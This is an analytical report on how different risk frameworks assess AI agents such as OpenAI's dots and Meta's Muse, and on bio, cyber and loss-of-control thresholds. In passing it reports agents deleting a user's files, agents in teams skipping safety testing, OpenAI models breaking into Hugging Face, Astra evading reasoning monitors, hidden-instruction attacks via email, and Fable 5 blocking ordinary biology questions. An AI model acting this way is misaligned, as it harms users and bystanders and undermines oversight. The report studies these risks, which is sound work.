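OpenAI's agents, called dots, followed on 29 September. The announcement, *Introducing dots*, calls them "always-on agents built to handle everything". Its Japanese version, *dots のご紹介* (2026), explains that a dot uses the GPT-6 Astra model, has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI extended dots to the EU on 2 December, as announced in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The suggested tasks include requesting a refund, looking for an apartment and rearranging volunteers' shifts.

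Some US subscribers can also let a dot make purchases. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) promises a security check for every purchase, but *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the eventual goal is to give agents more control. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users covers all of ChatGPT. Presumably far fewer people have a dot, since OpenAI offers dots on its paid plans.

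Most of these safeguards protect the user. A user who approves an email checks that it makes the right request and has little reason to consider whether the recipient minds dealing with software.

### Who the agent can affect

Suppose a company sells an agent like these in the EU, and a user gives it access to their email, browser, calendar and payments. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society. The assessor first describes the system, its intended and unintended uses, its data and the setting in which people will use it. The assessor next lists the parties the system affects directly, followed by any others, and then works out the benefits and harms for each party, including harms from failures and foreseeable misuse, and chooses measures to deal with them.

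For this agent, the list might begin like this:

| Affected party | What connects them to the agent | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Everything it can access | It deletes files or books the wrong flight |
| People who have written to the user | Email, calendar | It passes on a friend's medical news |
| People who receive its messages | Email | A landlord spends an hour bargaining with software |
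| Merchants | Browser, payments | A small shop has to answer hundreds of automated refund requests |
| Websites | Browser | Agents check for free tables every few seconds |
| Public bodies | Browser, email | A council investigates a complaint that the user never read |
| People who want the same thing | Browser, calendar, payments | A patient who telephones finds that the appointments have gone |

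Some of these harms have already happened, and other companies expect more of them. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that another developer's agent gained access to the email of Summer Yue, a Meta employee, and deleted Yue's files. It also reports that the restaurant-booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

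The people in the last row are the easiest to forget. They never receive a message from the agent and may never learn why they missed out.

Listing the parties doesn't settle which effects count as harms. Meta advertises that Muse can sell a car for more or lower a bill, and in both cases someone else ends up with less money. Ordinary bargaining isn't a harm, but inventing a rival offer to win a discount would be. In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had language models judge AI systems from the standpoint of different groups. The simulated groups disagreed on 20 of 30 risks for a system that blocks suspicious bank transactions, but on only 10 of 47 for a medical diagnosis system. No real patients or bank customers took part, so the figures mainly suggest where an assessor should expect disagreement.

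### The capability assessment

An assessor using a framework like OpenAI's looks first at the model. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, so the agent needs strong protection against misuse, and the company must guard the model against theft. These precautions matter a great deal because the product gives each customer a capable model with a browser and a computer. The people who have written to the user would not think to ask whether the agent could break into a power company.

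The capability assessment barely depends on the inbox. Its thresholds are the same whether the agent can only read email or can also send it, although this setting may matter most to the user's friends and colleagues. If the company switched to a weaker model that stayed below every threshold, the framework would call for fewer safeguards, even though the weaker model might well send more messages to the wrong person.

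### The EU AI Act and the private user

The EU AI Act has separate rules for the model and for the agent built on it. A model like GPT-6 Astra would almost certainly come under the systemic-risk rules, which deal with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

Whether the agent is a high-risk system depends on its intended purpose, which is hard to pin down for a product meant to handle everything. Suppose a couple ask their agent to read 40 applications to be their nanny and pick the best five. Recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses. The Act takes sales material into account, so a regulator could argue that an agent sold as handling "everything" is intended for recruitment too. The provider could reply that a general assistant is not a recruitment tool, or rule out such uses in its terms. Nobody has had to settle the question yet, because the high-risk duties don't start until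 December 2027.

The couple probably have no duties, because private users are not deployers under the Act. A recruitment agency that used the same software to choose the same nanny would be a deployer, even though the rejected applicants would lose the same job in both cases. The agency would have to follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight and tell the applicants that it was using a high-risk system.

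This gap has a sensible purpose, since few people would want a regulator to inspect how a family runs its household. EU data protection law has a similar exemption for purely personal activities, though it still binds companies that provide the means of processing the data. But the AI Act's exemption was written when a private person could do less with AI. An agent can now write to every landlord in a city within hours, which used to take an office full of staff.

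A single account can also fall on both sides of the boundary. OpenAI suggests that a dot could help somebody start a side business and then keep looking for customers. The owner is a private user when the dot plans a holiday and a deployer when it looks for customers, even if they change no settings.

One rule, Article 50, does protect outsiders. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A landlord should therefore be able to tell that an AI agent is negotiating. The rule is harder to apply when the agent drafts an email and the user approves it, because the message could count as the user's own.

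### The human rights assessment

An assessor who follows the UN Guiding Principles looks for the people whose rights are at stake, whether or not anyone in the case is a deployer. The nanny applicants have a right not to be discriminated against. The people who have written to the user have a right to privacy, and nobody asked them before an agent read their messages. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* cites a WIRED report that Meta's policy bars the company from looking at users' Muse data, but that it is still technically able to. Meta has announced an encrypted version that would prevent it from seeing the data.

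Suppose the user's sister has written to the user that she is HIV-positive. The user asks the agent to arrange a family trip, and the agent tells 12 relatives that the dates depend on her clinic visits. Only one person suffers, but the harm may be serious, and nobody can make the relatives forget. This harm would rank above thousands of tiresome refund requests because the Guiding Principles put severity first.

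Such accidents could be rare for each user and still common overall. If 10 million users' agents each sent five emails a week, and one email in a million revealed something this damaging, about 50 people would suffer every week. The error rate is invented, but the company could measure the real one with simulated inboxes.

The company should consult people who don't use the agent, such as receptionists, landlords and patients who book by telephone. It should also prevent the leaks and help remedy the harm, since its own product determined what was revealed. No regulator would make it do any of this under the Guiding Principles. Merchants would get less from the assessment, because a shop's lost profit is not usually a human rights violation.

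### The Safety Gate method

An agent sold to consumers probably counts as a product under the EU's general safety rules, as a chatbot does. The assessor has to describe how the agent could cause an injury. In one of Meta's own examples, Muse plans the menu for a dinner party and remembers the guests' dietary restrictions. If it missed an allergy, a guest could be harmed.

The path has three steps, with invented probabilities for each. One user in 20 lets the agent plan a meal for a guest with a life-threatening allergy. In one of every 200 such cases, the agent leaves the allergy out and the user doesn't notice. In one of every ten of those, the guest eats the dish and has a severe reaction.

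1/20 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 1/40,000

The injury could be fatal, so it has the highest severity, and its risk on the grid is high. The manufacturer could make the agent list each guest's allergies beside the menu before the user approves it. If this prevented nine out of ten mistakes, the probability would fall to 1 in 400,000 and the risk to medium.

This is a useful and easy improvement that probably none of the other assessors would suggest. But the method doesn't count the sister's lost privacy unless it made her ill, and it doesn't count the nanny's lost job or the shop's wasted time at all.

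| Assessment | Main concern | What has to happen | Who gets little or no protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability framework | Customers could use the model for major cyberattacks | The developer adds safeguards against misuse and theft | Anyone whose loss is too small to count as severe |
| EU AI Act | The purpose is open-ended, and people may not know they are dealing with AI | The provider makes the AI recognisable and meets the high-risk duties if they apply | People harmed by a private user's choices |
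| Human rights assessment | The agent reveals secrets or treats job applicants unfairly | The company should consult people, prevent harm and help to remedy it | Merchants and websites |
| Safety Gate | A mistake causes a physical or mental injury | The manufacturer reduces the risk, or withdraws a dangerous product | People who lose money, privacy or opportunities |

### When many people have an agent

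None of the four assessors would find much wrong with an agent that books a doctor's appointment. Suppose 100 people want the 20 appointments that a clinic releases at 8 a.m., and each has a 20% chance of getting one. If one of them gets an agent that always books within a second, the other 99 compete for 19 appointments, and each person's chance falls to 19.2%. An assessor who studied this agent would reasonably call the effect negligible.

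If ten people have such agents, the other 90 have an 11% chance of getting an appointment. If 20 people have them, everyone who phones is turned away. Each agent has done the same harmless thing, and the clinic still sees 20 patients, so a calculation of total harm might not show any change. Only people without an agent lose out, and they may be older or poorer than the rest.

Beyond the problem of competition, groups of agents can also get worse results for their own users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 simulated scenarios with up to five models. In each scenario, several users shared a scarce resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Sometimes each user had their own agent, and sometimes a single coordinator served everyone.

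The coordinator generally did better. In the computing scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers had more jobs than their budget could cover. Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for a coordinator using the same model. As the groups grew, more of the agents did nothing.

In the clinic, urgent patients needed appointments on a day already full, so the agents had to move another patient and find them a new time. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, separate GPT-5.6-sol agents managed both tasks for 57% of patients, compared with 93% for the coordinator. When all the facts came in one call, the difference shrank to four percentage points.

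The scenarios closest to Muse and dots involved personal assistants that shared a food order or a booking. One user had a particular request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before the message reached its working context. Agents also overrode one another's choices in most runs. In more than half of the runs with Claude models, at least one agent made an unsupported claim about a person. Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the models tested, judged this from the transcripts.

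The results have caveats, since language models helped to write the scenarios and the coordinator had the advantage of seeing every request. The gap also closed in the clinic when Opus 5 agents were given three extra instructions, including one to finish the booking before ending a call. They went from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

Individually sensible agents can also fail when they all belong to one team. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings.

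A single agent leaned towards safety. A team of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers, caught far fewer cases. The gap between the single agent and the team was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, and about one point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. Neither a model's ability nor its behaviour on one task predicted how a team would behave on another.

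Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others who could also deal with it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it missed patients and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between a single agent and a team. They explained less of the gap on the news task. The study covered only Claude models. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

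Nobody can assign a safety lead to the agents of a thousand strangers who want the same appointment, but the website they all use can do something similar. In the personal assistant scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases and required each agent to read its messages before checking out. With this requirement, 73% of the cases succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. So the party best placed to prevent the harm may be a booking site that didn't make the agents and that most rules treat as an outsider. Resy's ban is a cruder version of the same idea.

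### Why ordinary tests miss these effects

A model test measures how one agent responds to an input, and some group effects barely change those responses. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) demonstrates this with 24 groups of nine agents, each given a number in its prompt. The agents in a group all had the same number in one version of the experiment and nine different numbers in the other. Both versions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the agents were grouped.

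Agents using OpenAI's Sol model requested one of the shared resources 160 times in the first version and 158 times in the second, so the agents behaved almost identically when judged individually. But nine of the groups with different numbers completed all eight jobs, while no group with matching numbers did. Similar agents tend to make the same choice at the same moment, which is particularly dangerous when millions of people use the same model.

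An assessment of a single deployment misses the effect for a different reason. The assessor treats the rest of the world as fixed and asks what this agent adds. At the clinic, one agent added less than one percentage point. Somebody has to ask what would happen if a fifth of the patients had an agent to find the harm. Meta and OpenAI could each simulate this for their own customers, but neither can see how many of the other's agents are waiting for the same appointment.

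### Listing permissions instead of people

The obvious objection to assessing an agent by its impact is that nobody can list the affected parties in advance, because the agent chooses its own route through the web. In one of the 2026 testing incidents, a model entered a company it had no prior information about.

Better brainstorming helps a little. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a method that starts with a short list of roles, such as developer and end user. A language model takes each role in turn and names other roles that the system affects, until no new ones appear or it reaches a set limit. The model then suggests risks from the point of view of each role. In a trial on companion chatbots with 40 young users, teams that began with the resulting list found more risks than teams that began with a list from AI practitioners,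 especially risks to society as a whole. Applied to a personal agent, the method might lead from the user to a receptionist, and from the receptionist to the patients who telephone. It still identifies roles rather than named people, but that is enough to design a safeguard.

The better reply is that the company does know what the agent can reach, because somebody has to grant each permission.

| Permission | Who comes within reach | Can anyone undo a mistake? |
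|---|---|---|
| Read email and calendar | People who have written to the user | Usually, if nothing leaves the agent's computer |
| Send email | Anyone with an address | Rarely |
| Fill in web forms | Any organisation with a public form | Sometimes, if it notices in time |
| Pay up to a limit | Merchants, and people who want the same goods | Often, with a refund |

Official guidance for agents is similar. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026 by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy before they deploy it, and to decide which actions need a person's approval. It treats an agent that can change things as riskier than one that can only read, and considers whether an action is reversible. The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, published in February 2026 by the Center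 for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts a US government framework to agents. It recommends assessing the whole system as well as the model, and covers risks from agents that interact. Both documents are voluntary and mainly address organisations, so a private user's choices would again depend on the settings the maker offers.

Permissions have to be assessed together. An agent that can read email can pass on the sister's secret only if it also has a way to send information out, such as filling in web forms. A stranger could then try to make it do so by hiding instructions in an email it reads. An unrestricted browser also lets the agent reach almost every organisation with a website, so a list of permissions that includes one does little to narrow down who could be affected. The company would have to restrict the browser too, for instance by making the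 agent ask before it submits a form to an unfamiliar site.

The maker could also reassess the agent whenever it offers a new permission, such as sending email rather than only reading it, or spending freely within a budget rather than asking before each purchase. A model update might raise no new concern under a capability framework, and a change of settings wouldn't alter the intended purpose under the EU AI Act. But once OpenAI lets a dot buy things without asking, it will affect merchants and rival buyers differently, even if the model is the same.

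## Biological weapons and cyberattacks

A personal agent's permissions show roughly whom it can reach. Assessors can't identify the potential victims of a biological weapon in the same way, because they could be anyone, and cybercriminals often choose their targets only after finding out who is easy to break into. Assessors know more about what skills attackers have, what they lack, and what an AI model could supply. Companies have therefore based their thresholds for these dangers on the attacker.

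### Two thresholds for biology

In biology, an assessor can learn very little from a user's stated purpose. A question about how a virus spreads could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such programmes would be very unlikely to state their purpose on a customer form.

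Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
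| What the model does | Significantly helps them to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds |
| Scale of harm | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic's plan | Filters, vetting of users who are exempt from them, constant testing for ways round them, and security against theft | Protection at least as strong for more kinds of request, plus advice to policymakers on early detection and response |

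Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as one example, and not as California's SB 53 defines it.

The thresholds describe the attacker in detail but barely describe the victims. This is reasonable for a pandemic, because a company should try to prevent one regardless of who would die in it. The detail about the attacker also gives testers a concrete way to check whether the model would let such people succeed where they would otherwise fail.

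Crossing CB-2 would not automatically stop a release. Anthropic thinks every developer whose model reaches that level should be able to argue convincingly that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model, but says it cannot commit to this standard unilaterally.

### Close calls in 2026

Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, but CB-2 has been harder to judge. In June 2026 it decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for general release, with almost all biology queries blocked. This was more cautious than its CB-2 decision strictly required, and it also blocked biologists with ordinary questions.

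In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty", and gave only vetted users direct access. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside analysis of the public evidence, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2 but found the evidence limited. Anthropic relied mostly on the opinions of experts, possibly fewer than ten, who had tried to get dangerous help from the model. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers also estimated that the human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

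The reviewers were most concerned that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the verdict. The company had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers, such as acting autonomously, but had disclosed no such test for biology. Outside checks matter more as models approach the threshold, because a small error could then change the verdict. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that its next model, Mythos 5.2, was also below CB-2, but doubted that tests like these would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

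### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model that does well on biology tests may not be much help to someone doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised trial. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless stand-in.

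The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. All participants worked alone, without written procedures, and had to choose their own materials. The staff who graded the results did not know which group a sample came from.

| | With AI | Internet only |
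|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, so they overestimated both the novices and how much AI would help them.

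This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

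Models of that generation had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but the novices had trouble turning the models' knowledge into results, partly because they could not always recognise a wrong answer, and the models often recommended the wrong materials. Forty per cent of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

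### What the trial means for the thresholds

A written test can therefore greatly overstate the danger of novices using a model. In May 2025, a month before the trial, Anthropic turned on its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model helped novices enough to reach the company's threshold. Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial, and the results suggest that the protections may have come earlier than necessary.

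Whether that was a mistake depends on how much harm an error could cause. Suppose, with invented figures, that without AI there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made completing all three core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If the chance of an attack changed in the same proportion, AI would add 320 expected deaths a year, with a range from 310 fewer to 1,350 more. Laboratory work is only one part of an attack, so the true effect could be quite different. Even so, a trial that finds no statistically significant difference may not rule out a very important one.

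The trial provides little evidence about today's models because, for most of it, participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, people are getting better at using them, and some come with tools built for biologists. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also studied novices, so the result has little bearing on CB-2, which concerns teams that already have the practical skills these participants lacked.

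A company also could not run a trial like this before every release, since this one took eight weeks in the laboratory and another six months to publish. Such trials would be more useful as an occasional check on the faster tests. If novices with a 2026 model finished far more often than novices without one, companies would know that the gap between test scores and real ability had narrowed.

### Astra, a threshold that acted in time

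Cybersecurity provides the clearest case so far of a company acting on a capability threshold before a model had harmed anyone. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days.

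| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and extended monitoring to everything Astra did as an agent |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra, but kept its most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers |

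OpenAI restricted the work while it was still unsure, then looked for better evidence, which it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on an existing test, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed security flaws. Experts also had Astra examine a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

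An impact assessment could hardly have done this, because Astra had no customers yet and the people at risk were everyone who used that browser, that operating system, or any of the many other systems Astra might have broken into.

The threshold was only partly responsible for the new controls, however, because some were a response to a real break-in at Hugging Face by other OpenAI models a few weeks earlier. The restrictions were also brief. OpenAI released Astra to the public only 27 days after the first announcement, so the threshold affected how OpenAI released the model much more than whether it did. It is also impossible to count the attacks that the safeguards prevented.

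Some risk remained at release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That left about one request in twelve for filters and monitors to catch. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning when researchers told it to.

OpenAI acknowledged that the safeguards would also block some legitimate work by businesses and public agencies looking for weaknesses in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The company planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

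### Attacks that did not need the strongest models

While OpenAI was guarding Astra, attackers were using models that were easier to obtain. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen this rise since September. Attackers have combined automated tools that security professionals built for testing defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to a company's models without its permission.

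The NCSC said the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI mainly makes the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. Suppose one organisation in 200 has left a password where an outsider can find it. A criminal who checks ten organisations a week by hand will find one about every 20 weeks. Software that checks 1,000 a week will find about five a week, even though it is no more skilled than the criminal. A test of the hardest attack a model can carry out would not detect this change.

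*最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a table from Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, gives monthly counts of the reports the commission received of personal data leaks, or possible leaks, through unauthorised access.

| 2026 | Reports |
|---|---|
| April | 166 |
| May | 163 |
| June | 185 |
| July | 212 |
| August | 235 |
| September | 303 |
| 1–16 October | 830 |

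That is up from about 10 reports a day in September to 52 a day in early October. The leaks since April affected a cumulative 260 million people. This is about twice Japan's population because many people were affected by more than one leak. The figures are preliminary and leave out most banks and telecoms companies, which report to other authorities. They may also overcount attacks, since a company and its supplier can both report the same one.

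It is not clear how many of these attacks involved AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article by the staff of Nippon.com, says many are thought to have. Japan's National Cybersecurity Office has said only that attackers may have used AI to research and break into their targets, according to ScanNetSecurity's *今後も同種のサイバー攻撃続く恐れ 標的調査や侵害にAI使用の可能性* (2026). The office also found several cases in which basic protections were apparently inadequate, 梅林 (2026) reports in *政府、相次ぐ情報漏えいで事業者に注意喚起 「基本的な対策が不十分」な事例を複数確認*.

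Thresholds on the strongest models did not prevent these losses, and mostly could not have. Once anyone can download a model, its developer cannot take it back or watch how people use it. Resold access is more of a failure by the companies, because their safeguards depend on knowing who the customer is. Most of the individual losses were also far smaller than those the frameworks are meant to prevent.

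Guarding the strongest models can still be worthwhile. In late November the NCSC was still describing attacks on familiar weaknesses, but on 1 December it reported "a significant step up in cyber capability", after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test contained no deliberately planted flaw. If attackers could use models like these freely, good basic security might no longer be enough. A capability threshold can delay that access until cheaper models catch up, but the delay helps only if defenders use it to strengthen their security.

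### Who is exposed, and who should get help first

Impact-based assessment is useful here even though nobody can name the next victim. The organisations that reported possible leaks in Japan in late October included a life insurer, a discount retailer, a restaurant chain, an airline, and Kyushu University and its hospital, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). An assessor could not have predicted that list, but could have predicted that it would include organisations that hold a lot of personal data, run old systems or have few security staff. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

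An assessor would also notice how organisations depend on one another. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) cites a survey in which MM Research Institute counted 52 breaches at providers of outsourced online services in November, compared with fewer than ten a month until the summer. One attack, on the KARTE service, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies.

Each of those companies could have assessed its own risk sensibly and still missed the risk of a breach that affects all of them at once. Suppose a company that stores its own customer data has a 1% chance of a breach each year, and a specialist provider has a 0.5% chance. Moving to the provider halves the company's risk. If all 2,200 companies move, the expected number of affected companies falls from 22 a year to 11. But instead of a few breaches every month, there is now a small chance that all 2,200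 will lose their data on the same day, when there are not enough experts to help them all.

These dependencies matter for deciding who should get the strongest models for defence. OpenAI began with a small group of testers, which is sensible for a tool that could do damage if misused. An assessor who started from the people at risk would also consider how many others each defender protects, and whether those others can protect themselves.

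| Defender | Who depends on it | What would help most |
|---|---|---|
| The maker of widely used software | Everyone who installs it | Early access to the model, to find and fix flaws before attackers do |
| A provider that stores data for 2,200 companies | The companies and all their customers | Early access, and an outside check of its security |
| A regional hospital | Patients who cannot safely wait or go elsewhere | A government or supplier team that uses the model on its behalf, and a tested way to work without computers |
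| A water company | Every household in its area | The same kind of team, and help with old equipment that it cannot easily replace |
| A small clinic or shop | Its patients or customers | Automatic updates and working backups |

The hospital's patients have the most to lose, but giving the hospital an account would achieve little if it has two IT staff and no time to act on what the model finds. It may be better to give early access to the company that makes the hospital's software, on condition that it fixes the hospital's systems first. Finding more flaws also creates more work for everyone who has to install the fixes, including small clinics. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update.

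### When there is no victim to consult

This kind of analysis relies on records, so it works much better for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. Japan's regulator can count breaches, and a hospital that has been attacked can describe which services failed and for how long. But the records arrive late. When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws AI was finding. Three weeks later, the agency reported that attacks had been rising since September.

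An engineered pandemic has no comparable record. Under the UN Guiding Principles, it would rank near the top of any list because of its severity, but this would be true for every capable model, so the ranking would not help a company decide whether Mythos 5.1 needed stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. To decide that, the company has to know what each model can do.

Assessors can still learn something about the likely victims. COVID-19 showed which groups were most likely to die, which hospitals ran out of beds and which countries waited longest for vaccines. A public health agency could use this to decide where to watch for outbreaks and where to store protective equipment, and these measures would help whether or not an AI model had played any part. Anthropic plans to advise policymakers on early detection and response if a model reaches CB-2, which is a small step in this direction, but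 governments could start this work before then.

Consultation can also easily become one-sided in these cases. The people whom the safeguards hinder are easy to find, such as the biologist whose question Fable 5 refused and the security engineer whose work Astra interrupted. They have good reasons to complain, and a company loses business if it ignores them. The people whom the safeguards protect don't know that they would otherwise have been harmed, so a company that listened only to those it could reach would hear mostly arguments for weaker safeguards. Public health agencies and groups for patients with weak immune systems could speak for some of the people protected. Companies can also reduce the conflict by exempting researchers whose identity and work they have checked, as Anthropic does for some users of its filtered models.

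## Loss of control and gradual loss of human influence

A cyberattack or an engineered pandemic has a definite start, even if nobody can identify the victims beforehand. People could also lose control of AI gradually, without a single event that marks the loss. The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework concern a model that escapes its overseers' control. They do not fit a society that gradually hands over decisions to obedient models and later finds that it cannot take those decisions back.

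### Decisive and accumulative risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. Most writing about it concerns a sudden event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this decisive risk. The usual example is a superintelligent system that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do so. The paper's alternative is accumulative risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a shock causes a permanent collapse.

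Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

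Some invented figures show why separate assessments could miss this. Suppose a continental blackout has a 0.01% chance of leading to permanent collapse, and each of five disruptions doubles that chance. Assessed alone, each disruption raises it to only 0.02%, but together they raise it to 0.32%.

The story overlaps with decisive risk more than it first appears to, because its trigger is an enormous cyberattack, which capability thresholds are meant to prevent. A company that kept a model capable of such an attack from attackers would remove this trigger, but society would be just as vulnerable to the next shock.

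Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. COVID-19 is evidence that shocks spread, but it doesn't show that societies fail to recover from them. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh argues that the complexity is real and that a simpler model would leave it out, but concedes that researchers don't yet know which early warning signs to look for.

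### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that requires no triggering shock and no power-seeking AI. According to the paper, economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests reasonably well, partly because people influence them through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and deciding what to buy, and, less obviously, because these systems need people. For example, a government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has to keep those citizens fairly healthy, educated and willing to work.

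If AI does most work better and more cheaply, this second reason disappears. Companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. These effects also reinforce one another, since companies that grow rich from automation can spend money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

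Economic disempowerment can be relative or absolute. US workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, so in an economy of 100 units they would earn 60. If the economy grows tenfold while their share falls to 15%, they earn 150. They are two and a half times as rich but have lost most of their economic influence, which is relative disempowerment. If AI companies then bid up the price of land, energy and food fivefold, 150 units buy only as much of these necessities as 30 did before, half of what workers could afford at the start. The disempowerment is then becoming absolute, because people may struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks richer than ever.

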